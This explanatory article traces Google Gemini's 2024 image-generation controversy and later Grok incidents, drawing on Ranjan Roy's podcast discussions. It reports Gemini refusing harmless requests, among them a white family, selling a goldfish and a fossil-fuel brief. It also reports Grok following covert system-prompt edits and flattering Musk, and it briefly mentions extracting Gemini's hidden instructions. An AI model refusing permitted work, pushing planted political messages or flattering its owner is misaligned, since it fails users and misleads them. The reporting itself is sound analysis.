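# Ranjan Roy on Google Gemini's image generation controversy and AI bias

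## How Gemini came to draw historical figures wrongly

In February 2024 Google's chatbot, Gemini, drew people from history with the wrong race or sex. Users who asked for a German soldier of 1943 got Black and Asian soldiers, and a user who asked for a pope got a woman. Google apologised and switched off all pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Image generators have a known tendency to draw white people unless the request says otherwise, and men in most jobs. Google had tuned Gemini to correct this bias by showing a wider range of people, but the tuning also affected requests where the people's race or sex was a matter of historical fact.

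Ranjan Roy discussed the failure on the Big Technology Podcast the day after Google paused the feature, and again a week later. He and Can Duruk write the newsletter Margins, which they loosely describe as covering the business of the technology industry. Most weeks he discusses technology news with the podcast's host, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, and the show notes of the Big Technology Podcast (2026) still list him in that role in November 2026. In early 2024 Roy was a strategy executive at Adore Me, an online lingerie retailer, and did not work for a company that sells AI. He was already a keen user of AI. Weaver (2025), in *Building with words*, recounts how he automated the retailer's product descriptions in 2022, when Adore Me was a customer of the AI company Writer. Writer hired him in April 2025, according to The Org's *Ranjan Roy*, and he has had a commercial interest in the subject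 since then.

### From launch to pause

Google added image generation to its chatbot, then called Bard, on 1 February 2024, according to Android Authority's *Google Bard's latest update turns your words into AI images* (2024). The chatbot was renamed Gemini later that month. It passed requests for pictures to a separate model, Imagen 2. In its launch announcement, *Bard’s latest updates*, Google promised "wide-ranging visuals" and listed safeguards against violence, sexual content and pictures of named people. The announcement did not mention people's race or sex, or historical subjects.

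Complaints about Gemini's images of people built up on X, formerly Twitter, in the week of 19 February. A former Google employee posted the results of plain requests such as "a Swedish woman" and "an American woman", which nearly all showed people of colour, and called it "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge white people. Other complaints concerned historical figures. The news site Quartz reported that a request for a pope returned a woman and a Black man, and that one for a "historically accurate" medieval British king returned a female ruler and men of several races. Phan adds Vikings and the American founders in *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings &amp; the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*. Warren printed the full request that produced the German soldiers. The user had asked for an illustration of "a 1943 German Soldier" and got four pictures showing people of different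 races and both sexes. Elon Musk, who owns X and a rival AI company, spread the complaints further.

The news agency AP could not verify which requests had produced the viral images of a Black woman as a founder and of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era uniform. Some users claimed that the problem went well beyond historical figures, but Popular Science's staff could not replicate this, according to its article *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race*. Journalists did see the central fault for themselves. Robertson, in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, tested the app on 21 February. The prompt "The Founding Fathers" returned almost exclusively white men. The prompt "A US senator from the 1800s" returned what looked like Black and Native American women, although the first woman in the Senate, who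 was white, served in 1922. A colleague of Robertson's got racially mixed German soldiers from the mobile app.

That same day, Google admitted that Gemini was "missing the mark" on some historical pictures. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, wrote that Google would keep reflecting its global user base in response to open-ended requests, such as one for a person walking a dog, and would tune Gemini further for historical requests. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) quotes his post. Google paused the generation of all images of people on the morning of 22 February. Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president who ran Google's search engine, gave the company's explanation in a post on 23 February.

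### Why developers correct image models at all

An image model learns from a large collection of captioned pictures, then produces whatever best fits a new piece of text. If most photographs captioned "CEO" show white men, a white man is the best fit, so the model can draw one nearly every time, even though the photographs were more varied. Developers knew about this bias early. Phan recalls a study which found that DALL-E 2, the image model OpenAI released in 2022, drew white men 97% of the time for words like "CEO" and "director". The Google researchers who built the first Imagen that year gave social bias as one reason for not releasing a public demo.

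Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested image models without a chatbot altering the requests. They chose 20 occupations, ten historically male and ten historically female, and wrote five neutral requests for each, like "a photo of a nurse". Each of four generations of Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available models, produced 20 pictures per request. A face classifier then sorted the 8,000 pictures into men and women.

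Men made up 76.4% of the people drawn. The choice of jobs does not explain this, because women average about half of the workforce across the 20 occupations, weighted equally, in US labour statistics. Women are 48% of American scientists but were between 1% and 18% of the scientists drawn, depending on the model. They are 82% of social workers but were 22% of those drawn by one version. The share of men across the four generations of models was 77.0%, 77.3%, 81.0% and then 70.1%, so newer models did not steadily improve. The classifier is a weak point, since one author checked it by hand on only 50 pictures (the two agreed on 48), but it would have to be wrong very often, and always in the same direction, to produce gaps this large.

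A more recent Google model has a different skew. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for "a person", "someone", "an individual" and "a human being", 400 times each per model. A classifier labelled 96.4% of the 3,200 faces white. Women appeared in 93.7% of Google's pictures, while 70.6% of OpenAI's showed men. Balestri suggests that Google may have over-corrected for the old male bias, but this is a guess, because the study looked only at outputs. The figure for race also warrants caution.

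Pixel measurements of skin don't match that 96.4% well. For the prompt "a person", about 71% of the faces Google's model generated fell into the third or fourth of six skin types, ordered from palest to darkest. Make-up and warm lighting may explain part of the mismatch.

A developer could reduce the skew by training on more varied pictures, but Phan notes that retraining is often impractical, and Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* notes that the companies dislike paying for content. Changing the text of a request is much less work. Platformer also gives a reason to vary the pictures that is unrelated to training data. A chatbot often has no information about who is using it or whom they expect to see, so a varied set is more likely to include a picture that suits them.

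### How a request changes on its way to the image model

Developers call the technique prompt rewriting, or prompt transformation. With "a 1943 German soldier" it would go like this:

1. The user types the request into the app, and the chatbot's language model identifies it as a request for a picture.
2. A language model writes new text for the image model. Where the request mentions a person without giving race or sex, it supplies them, and varies them from one picture to the next. One request might become "a white German soldier in 1943", "a Black German soldier in 1943" and "an Asian woman in German uniform, 1943". (These phrases are illustrations, not leaked text.)
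3. The image model draws each version. It receives only the new text, and a Black German soldier is a correct response to that text.
4. The app shows the pictures under the user's original words. The additions usually stay out of sight, so the user sees a blunder about history.

The problem is the condition that triggers the second step. OpenAI announced in 2022 that it was applying such a technique to DALL-E, and Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* quotes the condition as a prompt about a person "that does not specify race or gender, like 'firefighter.'" A prompt for a 1943 German soldier also meets this condition because it doesn't state either one. A human reader would infer the soldier's probable race and sex from the date and the army, but a rule that checks only for explicit words doesn't take that context into account.

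In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) confirms that the feature ran on Imagen 2 and that Google had tuned it to show a range of people, but the post never mentions rewriting users' requests. The evidence for rewriting comes from outside the company. According to Maginative, about two weeks before the pause, the AI specialist Peter Gostev published a way to make Gemini reveal its hidden instructions for images, and observed that it explicitly added ethnicities to users' requests. When Robertson asked for a senator, the reply offered "diverse" senators, a word Robertson had not typed. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* describes a test in which ImageFX, another Google tool that used Imagen 2, returned historically accurate soldiers. Since both products used the same image model, Gemini's errors probably came from what it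 did to the request. Phan was more cautious, writing that nobody outside the company could be certain, though the pictures gave strong hints.

Gemini would not have depicted the past reliably even without the rewriting. For *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) had three open image models make 30,000 pictures of 100 everyday activities in ten periods from the 17th century on. They then compared the people in the pictures with estimates of who would plausibly have been there. One model, FLUX.1, drew too many men even in cooking scenes, yet filled 17th- and 18th-century education scenes with women. White people were generally overrepresented, but religious and farming scenes had sudden surpluses of other groups. The estimates came from another AI model, GPT-4o, and the researchers call them coarse, so the exact sizes of the gaps deserve little weight.

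The only detailed account of Google's system is Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear*, which relies on unnamed people close to the project. It was published by Pirate Wires, an opinionated outlet hostile to the company's diversity programmes. In this account, Gemini sent each request for a picture to a second, smaller language model that only rewrote requests. Google had trained that model on examples from a third one, which worked from a diversity "preamble" several pages long. In Solana's example, "show me an auto mechanic" became a series of requests for an Asian mechanic, an African American woman, a Native American and so on. The image model then checked the new text against safety rules on topics such as self-harm and children, drew the pictures, and checked those too before returning them.

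Solana's account matches Gostev's main observation, that ethnicities were added to the text, and it would help explain why the error was so hard to catch. A small model trained on examples would probably have treated medieval kings and wartime soldiers like any other subject, unless the examples included plenty of them left unchanged. But Solana publishes no document to support his account, and Google neither confirms nor denies it in its post.

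### The two faults Google admitted

The famous pictures show the first fault Raghavan described. Someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may well want a range of people, but a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should produce what it describes. Raghavan wrote that Google's tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said the following Monday that Google had applied a well-intended feature "too bluntly".

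Some prompts make clear who should be pictured, but many do not. Robertson points out that an all-white set of pictures makes historical sense for the German army of 1943 but much less for "an American woman", where four invented portraits have to represent a varied population. A picture of a 19th-century Senate that includes Black and Native American women is a clear error, and it hides the discrimination that kept them out. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work, and that the people working on it at Google probably lacked the resources to get it right in time.

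Google's co-founder Sergey Brin blamed the failure mostly on a lack of thorough testing, in remarks that Fortune (2024) reported on 4 March. His explanation is hard to reconcile with Solana's sources, who said that people had warned the team about "overdiversification" before launch. Both could be true if the warnings were general and nobody tested the historical requests, but the public evidence does not settle the question. It soon became part of a wider dispute over Google's culture and management.

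The second fault was that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* describes a screenshot in which Gemini declined to draw a white family, on the ground that it could not make images that "specify ethnicity or race". It drew a Black family when asked for one. Rewriting cannot explain this difference, since both requests already named a race. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any particular group.

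The cause of other refusals is less clear. AP found on 23 February that Gemini would not draw the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square, but by then Google had paused pictures of people, which may explain why it would not draw protests. In one case, however, the chatbot's stated reason was the risk of misinformation or of trivialising a sensitive topic, which sounds more like the caution that Raghavan described. On 21 February, Robertson had found that the desktop version refused to draw German soldiers and a 19th-century American president, while the mobile app still produced the soldiers. Google may have been adding emergency blocks as the complaints came in. Raghavan wrote only that the model grew more cautious "over time", a period of three weeks at most, and did not explain how.

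## Roy's discussion of the cause, February to April 2024

Kantrowitz and Roy discussed Gemini's pictures late in their episode of 23 February, after Nvidia's share price and Reddit's IPO. Two of the eleven topics in the show notes for Big Technology Podcast's *Secrets of NVIDIA's Surge, Google Gemini's Image Generation Disaster, Reddit IPO* (2024) concern the pictures: whether the failure was "a product of woke culture or bad AI", and whether it was "an emergent runaway capability". A week later they discussed Google itself. The topics in Big Technology Podcast's *Elon Sues OpenAI, Should Sundar Stay?, RIP Apple Car* (2024) include "the chaos inside Google's organization" and whether Sundar Pichai was the right chief executive.

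The notes record only questions, so they don't show what Roy thought the cause was or where he and Kantrowitz differed. Google published Raghavan's explanation on the day the first episode came out, and the two men may have recorded the episode without having read his post. What other people found out in the following weeks partly answers their questions.

### Woke culture or bad AI

"Woke" is a mostly hostile label for left-wing attitudes to race and gender. People who blamed woke culture attributed Gemini's pictures to the politics of the people who built it. Baker (2024) made one of the strongest versions of this claim, arguing in *Google’s Gemini Tells Us Exactly What’s Wrong with Silicon Valley* that the pictures were deliberate. The idea spread quickly on the American right. Platformer noted that the New York Post put the story on its cover and that House Republicans shared it with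 the caption "Joe Biden's America".

Former employees supplied most of the testimony for this view. Block and Reingold (2024) interviewed several of them for *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, published by The Free Press, an American news site. The former employees described pressure not to hire white men, and said that engineers had to state the "DEI impact" (the effect on diversity, equity and inclusion) of even tiny software fixes. Shaun Maguire, a partner in Google's investment arm until 2019, said the pictures had not shocked him, because he saw them as a symptom of a culture that had been changing for years. A former Google AI researcher, who asked not to be named, said the model was "just a reflection of the people who trained it".

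Much of this is about hiring and promotion, which is only loosely related to how Gemini drew a German soldier. Maguire worked in venture capital and had left more than four years before the launch, and a spokesperson for the investment arm called his claims "baseless and factually inaccurate". The rule about DEI impact is more relevant. It would have made engineers think about diversity with every change, and if no similar rule made them think about historical accuracy, the result might look a lot like Gemini. Block and Reingold's article also overstates what the app did. According to one caption, Gemini drew only people of colour when asked for the Founding Fathers, but Robertson had got almost exclusively white men for the same subject. The images in the article came from X, where people shared the most striking results.

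Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, changed his view of the cause within days. On 21 February he called Google timid, saying it had tuned its models too hard because it feared accusations of bias. Then users started posting Gemini's written answers. Gemini would not help to promote meat, write a brief about fossil fuels or sell a goldfish, and it gave no clear answer when asked whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality (the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike) had done more harm. Thompson reasoned that a timid company would avoid such opinions, and that Gemini's had a consistent political slant.

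The written answers matter because prompt rewriting can't explain them. An instruction to vary the people in pictures has no bearing on a brief about fossil fuels, so something else must have pushed the text in the same direction. But the refusal to help sell a goldfish isn't political and looks more like the excessive caution that Raghavan admitted. Thompson has little direct evidence for his further claim that Google came to feel obliged to tell users what to believe. He cites a leaked video of a staff meeting after the 2016 election, at which executives expressed dismay at the result. Google replied at the time that nobody at the meeting had suggested that politics influenced its products.

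Thompson's account of company culture is more convincing. He borrows from Edgar Schein, a scholar of organisations, the idea that a successful company's basic assumptions become almost impossible to debate, and that its staff reinterpret events to fit them. His example is Microsoft, whose workers paraded hearses for the iPhone and the BlackBerry when they finished Windows Phone 7. They didn't mean to build a phone system that would fail, but they took Microsoft's dominance for granted and couldn't see that the market had already moved on. In the same way, a team at Google that assumed more variety was an improvement could look at a varied set of medieval kings and see nothing wrong. Thompson draws a harsher conclusion, but his comparison doesn't require anyone at Google to have wanted to misrepresent history.

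Google had an ordinary product reason to vary its pictures, which supports the view that bad engineering was the cause. OpenAI had announced a similar technique in 2022, so Google's use of it can be explained without reference to the company's politics. Brin blamed poor testing. Phan thinks critics took technical inaccuracies as proof of an ideological agenda, and connects their reaction to a memo that the engineer James Damore circulated at Google in 2017, which called the company an ideological echo chamber. Google fired Damore. Maguire, by contrast, thinks the firing emboldened activists inside the company.

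Nate Silver, the statistician and election forecaster, wrote on 23 February that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed" and that requests for Vikings or ice hockey players were "the base case, not an edge case". A tester could easily have found the problem. Silver wanted to know how a company of Google's size had approved a product with such predictable behaviour. The defence that "we didn't test enough" doesn't settle this, because it leaves open why Google didn't test more.

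Some evidence would separate the two explanations, if Google released it or somebody leaked it:

- The instructions given to the rewriting model. A sentence telling it to diversify historical figures would show intent. If the instructions never mentioned history, an oversight is much more likely.
- The record of tests before launch. Perhaps nobody typed "medieval king". Perhaps somebody did, saw the result and passed it, which would point to the team's values.
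- The treatment of subjects who were not white. A blunt rule should put white people among Zulu warriors or samurai as readily as it puts Asian people among Vikings, while a politically selective one would leave them alone. Even this test isn't clean, since a language model might take "samurai" to have specified an ethnicity already.
- What became of the warnings that, according to Solana's sources, the team received before launch. The reasons people gave for going ahead would probably tell more than anything else.

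Only small parts of this are public. Gemini would draw a Black family but refused to draw a white one, which shows that it treated groups unequally. However, it refused that request rather than rewriting it, and Raghavan wrote that Google had not intended the refusal.

The images of Black and Asian people as Nazi soldiers are good evidence against intent, because someone trying to make the past look more diverse for political reasons would be unlikely to start with them. A rule applied without regard to context does produce such images. Baker's claim that the outputs were deliberate is therefore hard to accept, at least for the best-known images.

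Culture could still have contributed, even if the engineering was bad. Solana quotes someone close to the image system who said that the team spent "probably half of our engineering hours" on diversity. Even a far smaller share would suggest that the team guarded carefully against one kind of error and hardly at all against its opposite. Solana's sources also said that people on the team misunderstood the scandal afterwards, thinking the problem was that Black and Asian Nazis had offended people of colour rather than that white people were missing from historical images. If these unnamed sources are right, the team's assumptions affected which errors it noticed and would also have affected which tests it thought to run. Culture would then explain why the team put so much effort into the rule and why so few people opposed it, though applying it to the German army would still be a failure of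 engineering.

### Whether the behaviour was emergent

AI researchers use "emergent" in a fairly strict sense, for abilities that seem to be missing from small models and then appear in a larger one, at a size that could not be predicted from the small models' results. People also use the word more loosely, for any behaviour that nobody designed and that arises from interactions between a system's parts. "Runaway" adds that the behaviour has escaped its makers' control.

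Gemini's historical pictures don't fit the strict meaning of "emergent". Raghavan did not connect them to the size of any model, and in Solana's account a small model added the ethnicities. They don't fit the loose meaning well either, because Google designed the push for variety and failed to limit where it applied. Anyone who knew the rule and thought of a medieval king could have predicted the result.

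Solana's account complicates this slightly. If the rewriting model learned from examples, it had no written rule, and its developers could find out how broadly it applied what it had learned only by testing it. Such a model is less predictable than a rule, but that is normal in machine learning, and testing a few dozen historical subjects would have been enough to reveal the problem.

The growing caution is a better candidate for emergent behavior. Google did not want it, and Raghavan wrote that the model had started "wrongly interpreting some very anodyne prompts as sensitive". Developers teach a chatbot to refuse by giving it examples of requests it should decline, and it may also decline harmless requests that resemble them. Nobody designs those extra refusals, so they are emergent in the loose sense. But they weren't a runaway process, because a released chatbot becomes more cautious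 only when someone retrains it or changes the instructions and filters around it. If Gemini's caution grew after the launch, people at Google caused it by making changes without foreseeing the effect.

The written answers fit the idea best, and they only became a large part of the controversy after the episode of 23 February. Block and Reingold quote Brin, a Google founder, telling a room of entrepreneurs in early March, "We haven't fully understood why it leans left in many cases". He added that Google had not intended this. In the same article, the former researcher replies that a model is "just a series of decisions that humans have made". Both men can be right. Developers decide which texts to train on, whom to hire to rate the answers and what to tell those raters. Each decision may look neutral to the person who makes it, but together they can produce a political lean that does not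 appear in any one of them.

Raghavan also hinted at the emergent defence in his post. He wrote that hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with apparent confidence, are a known problem with all such models, and that sometimes "the AI just gets things wrong". He would not promise that Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or offensive results. This is a fair general caution, but it explains the images of soldiers poorly, because a hallucinating model makes something up, whereas the image model had probably followed its rewritten prompt correctly.

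Google deserves more blame if the cause was a rule that ignored context than if it was an ability that appeared without warning. Such an ability is difficult or impossible to test for, while a rule that ignores context is much easier to catch. For the pictures, which Kantrowitz and Roy were discussing that day, the evidence is strongly against an emergent runaway capability.

### Disorder inside Google, and whether Pichai should stay

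By 1 March the argument had moved from the image feature to the people running the company. Pichai had written to staff about Gemini that week, and somebody leaked the memo to the news sites Semafor and The Verge. *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff for offending customers with Gemini AI bias* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that Google confirmed the memo was genuine. "Some of its responses have offended our users and shown bias", Pichai wrote, and he called this completely unacceptable. He described Google's mission to organise the world's information as "sacrosanct", and wrote that all its products, including new AI products, had to give people accurate and unbiased information.

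Pichai went further than Raghavan, whose public post called the pictures inaccurate, offensive, embarrassing and wrong but never used the word "bias". But the sentence Hetzner quotes leaves open whom the bias had favoured and which users had taken offence. Hetzner read it as an admission of favouritism towards ethnic minorities, while an employee who thought the real offence was the Black Nazis could have read it as agreement. Solana complained that Pichai had not described in any detail what had violated the public's trust. That seems fair, because a team can't correct an error that its chief executive hasn't identified.

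Kantrowitz published an essay, *Inside the Crisis at Google* (Kantrowitz, 2024), on the day of the episode. He summarized his position in the subtitle: "Culture war narratives give Google's organizational coherence a bit too much credit." Imposing an ideology on products takes a good deal of coordination, and Kantrowitz doubted that Google had it. He found the disarray strange in a company whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had compared AI to electricity and fire in January 2018. In the longer extract that TheWrap published, he called the crisis the worst moment of Pichai's tenure and quoted an employee who had never seen morale so low. The topic list for that day's episode similarly presents chaos inside Google as the cause of the Gemini failure, but this does not establish that Roy agreed.

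Although hostile to Google's diversity programmes, Solana reached a conclusion similar to Kantrowitz's. He called the politics "only a symptom" and gave two larger causes. New AI products threatened the search business that paid for everything else, and, "probably more importantly, nobody's in charge". His sources described thousands of people working on the same project but rarely together. The trust and safety staff who dealt with generated content had not built on the policies the search team had developed over many years, and offers of help with Gemini from other teams were lost or ignored. None of the people he spoke to could identify one person responsible for the failure.

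This would explain how Google could have received warnings and still not tested the obvious cases, because the people with experience of sensitive searches worked in a different part of the company from those building the image feature. Disorder is a plausible reason why nobody stopped the rule, but it doesn't explain why anyone wanted it. If Solana has described the elaborate rewriting system correctly, its builders coordinated with some care.

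Solana's sources also warrant some caution. He describes them as a "flood" of employees eager to speak about the company's problems, and contented employees had less reason to contact him. Many of their stories have no visible connection to image generation, including those about pronouns, discouraged engineering phrases such as "build ninja", and the renaming of an affinity group for people over 40.

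Thompson drew the most drastic conclusion, that Google should remove employees who used its products to pursue a political programme and the managers who had let them, "up to and including CEO Sundar Pichai". He again used Microsoft as his model. Steve Ballmer, its chief executive in the iPhone's early years, never gave up on a strategy centred on Windows, and the culture changed only under his successor, Satya Nadella. At his first public event, Nadella announced a version of Office for Apple's iPad. One Google engineer told Solana that Pichai was "the Ballmer of Google".

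The comparison is weaker than it looks. Microsoft had lost an entire market by the time Ballmer left, whereas Google had a three-week-old feature that it could switch off in a morning. Thompson himself wrote that Google's revenue and profits were as high as ever and that its new model, Gemini 1.5, was an incredible breakthrough. A single bad launch is weak grounds for dismissing a chief executive unless it belongs to a longer pattern. Solana argued that it did, listing social networking and augmented reality among the markets where Google had tried and failed. OpenAI, the rival that had embarrassed Google most, was also having a bad week. Musk had just sued it, the Securities and Exchange Commission was looking into its conduct, and another topic on 1 March was whether OpenAI's chaos made Google look good.

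Pichai was still chief executive when the New York Times podcast Hard Fork interviewed him at Google's developer conference in 2026, and the reading list in Hard Fork's *Our Field Trip to Google I/O* includes an article on how Google was starting to win the AI race. This counts against the prediction that Google could not recover under him. The critics may still have read the company correctly in February 2024, because Google may have changed partly in response to them. Solana had also guessed that Brin would soon take a larger role, and Fortune reported at the start of March 2024 that Brin had "kind of" come out of retirement to work on AI.

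### Roy at Google Cloud Next

Six weeks after the argument over Pichai, the mood around Google had changed. Big Technology Podcast's *Google's AI Narrative Is Flipping, Microsoft Hedges Its OpenAI Bet* (12 April 2024) lists topics including the "flipping" of Google's AI narrative, "Ranjan's reflections from Google Cloud Next" and whether Google was right to bet on selling AI to businesses. The list does not mention Gemini's February images. The wording suggests that Roy attended Cloud Next, Google's annual conference for customers of its computing services, but the notes do not include his reflections or indicate whether he had revised an earlier opinion.

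Thompson's writing from the same week suggests what had impressed people. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian*, he noted that the conference's keynote was almost entirely about AI, and he judged Google "very well placed" to sell it to businesses. He had wanted Pichai gone in February, but the two views were consistent. He had always thought that Google had the research and the infrastructure, and he objected to what its culture did with them.

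Roy could have admired the cloud business without changing his mind about Gemini. His employer, Adore Me, already used AI and was the kind of customer Google was courting. Raghavan had stressed that the Gemini app was separate from Google's underlying models, and ImageFX, which used the same image model, had drawn soldiers accurately. A business that bought access to the models would not necessarily get the chatbot's tuning. It would still have reason to worry about a supplier that had released a product without trying the obvious requests.

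## Later cases of tuned models that Roy discussed

Four days after Google paused Gemini's pictures of people, Hassabis said he hoped to have the feature back within a couple of weeks, but it took six months. On 28 August 2024 Google announced that the feature would return with a newer image model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying subscribers using the app in English. Gemini would still not produce photorealistic images of identifiable people, pictures of children, or very gory, violent or sexual scenes.

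None of these limits concerns race or history. Google attributed the repair to technical changes, better sets of test prompts, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a product fail. Of these, the test prompts most directly address Brin's complaint about poor testing. But Google did not publish the prompts or the rule it now used for choosing who appeared in a picture, so outsiders could judge the repair only by its results.

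### Nano Banana

A year later Google's image generation was a commercial success. In August 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, better known by its code name, Nano Banana. Roy and Kantrowitz discussed it on 5 September, but the episode's published topics do not include Roy's opinion. Ditter (2025), in *Why everyone's talking about Google's Nano Banana*, credited the feature with helping Gemini overtake ChatGPT and reported privacy concerns. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) recalls that ChatGPT's image feature brought OpenAI 100 million new users in a week in March 2025. He judges that Nano Banana eclipsed that feature and that Nano Banana Pro, released in November, extended Google's lead.

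Nano Banana also works differently from Imagen 2, which made the 2024 pictures using only the text that the chatbot sent it. In TWIML AI's *Inside Nano Banana and the Future of Vision-Language Models with Oliver Wang* (2025), Nano Banana's technical lead discusses a shift from specialised image generators to general models that handle both text and pictures, and explains how the new model uses Gemini's knowledge of the world. When one system both reads the request and draws the picture, what it has learned about the German army can affect how it draws a soldier of 1943. That should make historical errors less likely, though a developer can still add hidden instructions to such a model.

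Nano Banana is also the Google model that Balestri tested in 2026. Its mostly white, mostly female faces seem at odds with Krawczyk's promise that images for open-ended requests would keep reflecting Google's worldwide users. If Balestri's classifier was even roughly right, the model no longer over-corrects for race on such requests, though it may for sex. However, the Gemini app may add instructions that the bare model lacks, and Balestri did not ask for popes or Vikings, so the study can't show whether Google fixed the fault that made Gemini notorious.

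### Grok and "white genocide"

The next case on Roy's episodes involved text from Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. Musk had been one of Gemini's loudest critics. Grok replies publicly when someone mentions it in a post on X. For several hours on 14 May 2025, it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, regardless of what people had asked. The phrase refers to the claim that white South Africans, especially farmers, are victims of an organised campaign of killing. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had promoted the claim, which a South African court had dismissed that February as "clearly imagined".

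404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked Grok for the statistics of Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson and got a reply that turned to white genocide. xAI later said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the reply bot's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning. According to xAI, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke the company's internal policies. The statement did not name the person or quote the instruction.

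The system prompt explains why even posts about baseball were affected. Each time someone mentions Grok, the software places xAI's standing instructions before the user's post in the text it gives the model, whether the post is about farm murders or baseball. An instruction unrelated to the question usually has little effect on the reply, but an order to give a particular response is more likely to affect it, especially if the order doesn't state when it applies. The result was probably much cruder than whoever made the change intended. A subtler instruction, limited to questions about South Africa, might have gone unnoticed for weeks.

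xAI had been through something similar three months earlier. In February users discovered that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin attributed the change to an employee who had acted without approval. Babuschkin said the employee, who had come from OpenAI, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and the company reversed the change. One such incident could be a lapse. A second within three months suggests that xAI let individual employees edit the instructions of a very public product with little or no review.

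Both changes favoured Musk's views or interests, which made many people suspect him, but xAI did not say in either statement that he had ordered anything. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* points out that Grok had often contradicted him, including on immigration and transgender issues. These contradictions show that xAI had not managed to make Grok repeat Musk's opinions, but they also give a motive for someone to try.

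After the May incident, xAI promised to review changes to Grok's prompt, have a team monitor its answers around the clock, and publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. In the published prompt, xAI told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. This instruction also affected answers where it made little sense. In one widely shared reply, Grok listed the actor Timothée Chalamet's films and then warned that mainstream sources might be pushing a narrative about his career.

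Kantrowitz (2025), in the *Big Technology Podcast* show notes for 16 May, listed "Grok's 'white genocide' messaging campaign", "What's in a system prompt, with a look inside Grok's", and "The truth about Timothée Chalamet", which probably refers to that reply. Roy and Kantrowitz therefore seem to have gone through the text of Grok's prompt, which they could not have done with Gemini's in February 2024. "Messaging campaign" implies that somebody meant Grok to spread the claim, but the phrase comes from the show notes, so it can't count as Roy's view.

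### Grok's praise of Musk

In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement Willison quotes, xAI blamed a system prompt that included the sentence "You tell it like it is" and an instruction not to be afraid of offending the politically correct. By then, outsiders could follow xAI's fixes line by line.

xAI released Grok 4 the next day. When a user asked "What do you think?", it reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said about the subject. This behavior did not require an instruction to agree with Musk. To correct it, xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis", and Willison linked to the public record of the change.

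Grok's lean towards Musk became absurd in November 2025, when users posted answers in which it judged him fitter overall than the basketball player LeBron James and placed his intelligence among the greatest in history. Big Technology Podcast's *Google Pushes OpenAI, Bezos Returns, AI’s No. 1 Hit* (2025) lists "Grok glazes Elon" as a topic of the 21 November episode, "glazing" being slang for excessive flattery. The list does not indicate what Roy thought of it.

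Musk posted on X that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into saying absurdly positive things about him. Adversarial prompting means wording a request to push a model into an answer it would not normally give. Some users surely did this, because once the joke had spread, people competed to get the most ridiculous answer. But asking whether Musk or James is fitter is hardly adversarial, and a model without a bias toward Musk would have picked James, the professional athlete.

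Asking Grok the same questions with another executive's name in place of Musk's would have helped to settle the matter. If Grok had flattered everyone, the fault would have been ordinary sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they probably want to hear. If it had flattered only Musk, users' wording could not fully explain the flattery. The more likely source would then be the model's training or the searches for Musk's views that xAI had tried to correct in July, and publishing a system prompt reveals neither.

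### How the Grok cases compare with Gemini

The published topics don't show Roy linking Grok to Gemini. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, linked them soon after the May incident in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*. She recalled that Gemini's pictures had set off an outcry about whether powerful companies could nudge politics through their AI. She added that even users who specifically asked Gemini for male popes or white Founding Fathers got more varied ones. If she is right, Google's rewriting went further than OpenAI's, which left such requests alone.

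| Case | What changed | Who could see the change | Which way the output leaned | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, February 2024 | Google's tuning, probably through hidden rewriting of requests | Google staff, and a few outsiders who coaxed out the instructions | Towards varied race and sex, even against the historical record | Users posted the pictures |
| Grok, February 2025 | A line in the system prompt about Musk, Trump and misinformation | Anyone who got Grok to show its prompt | Towards shielding Musk and Trump | Users read the prompt |
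| Grok, May 2025 | An unauthorised instruction in the reply bot's prompt | xAI staff; the company began publishing prompts afterwards | Towards a claim that Musk had promoted | Grok raised it in unrelated answers |
| Grok, November 2025 | Unknown; Musk blamed users' prompts | Nobody outside xAI, if the cause was training | Towards flattering Musk | Users posted the answers |

Gemini and the May version of Grok failed similarly. In each case, somebody added an instruction that users could not see, it applied to far more requests than it should have, and the irrelevant results revealed it. But Google was trying to correct a measured bias in image models, and its feature would have been reasonable if it had exempted historical subjects. Instructing a model to give a set answer on a disputed political claim has no comparable justification, even when the instruction affects only questions about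 that claim.

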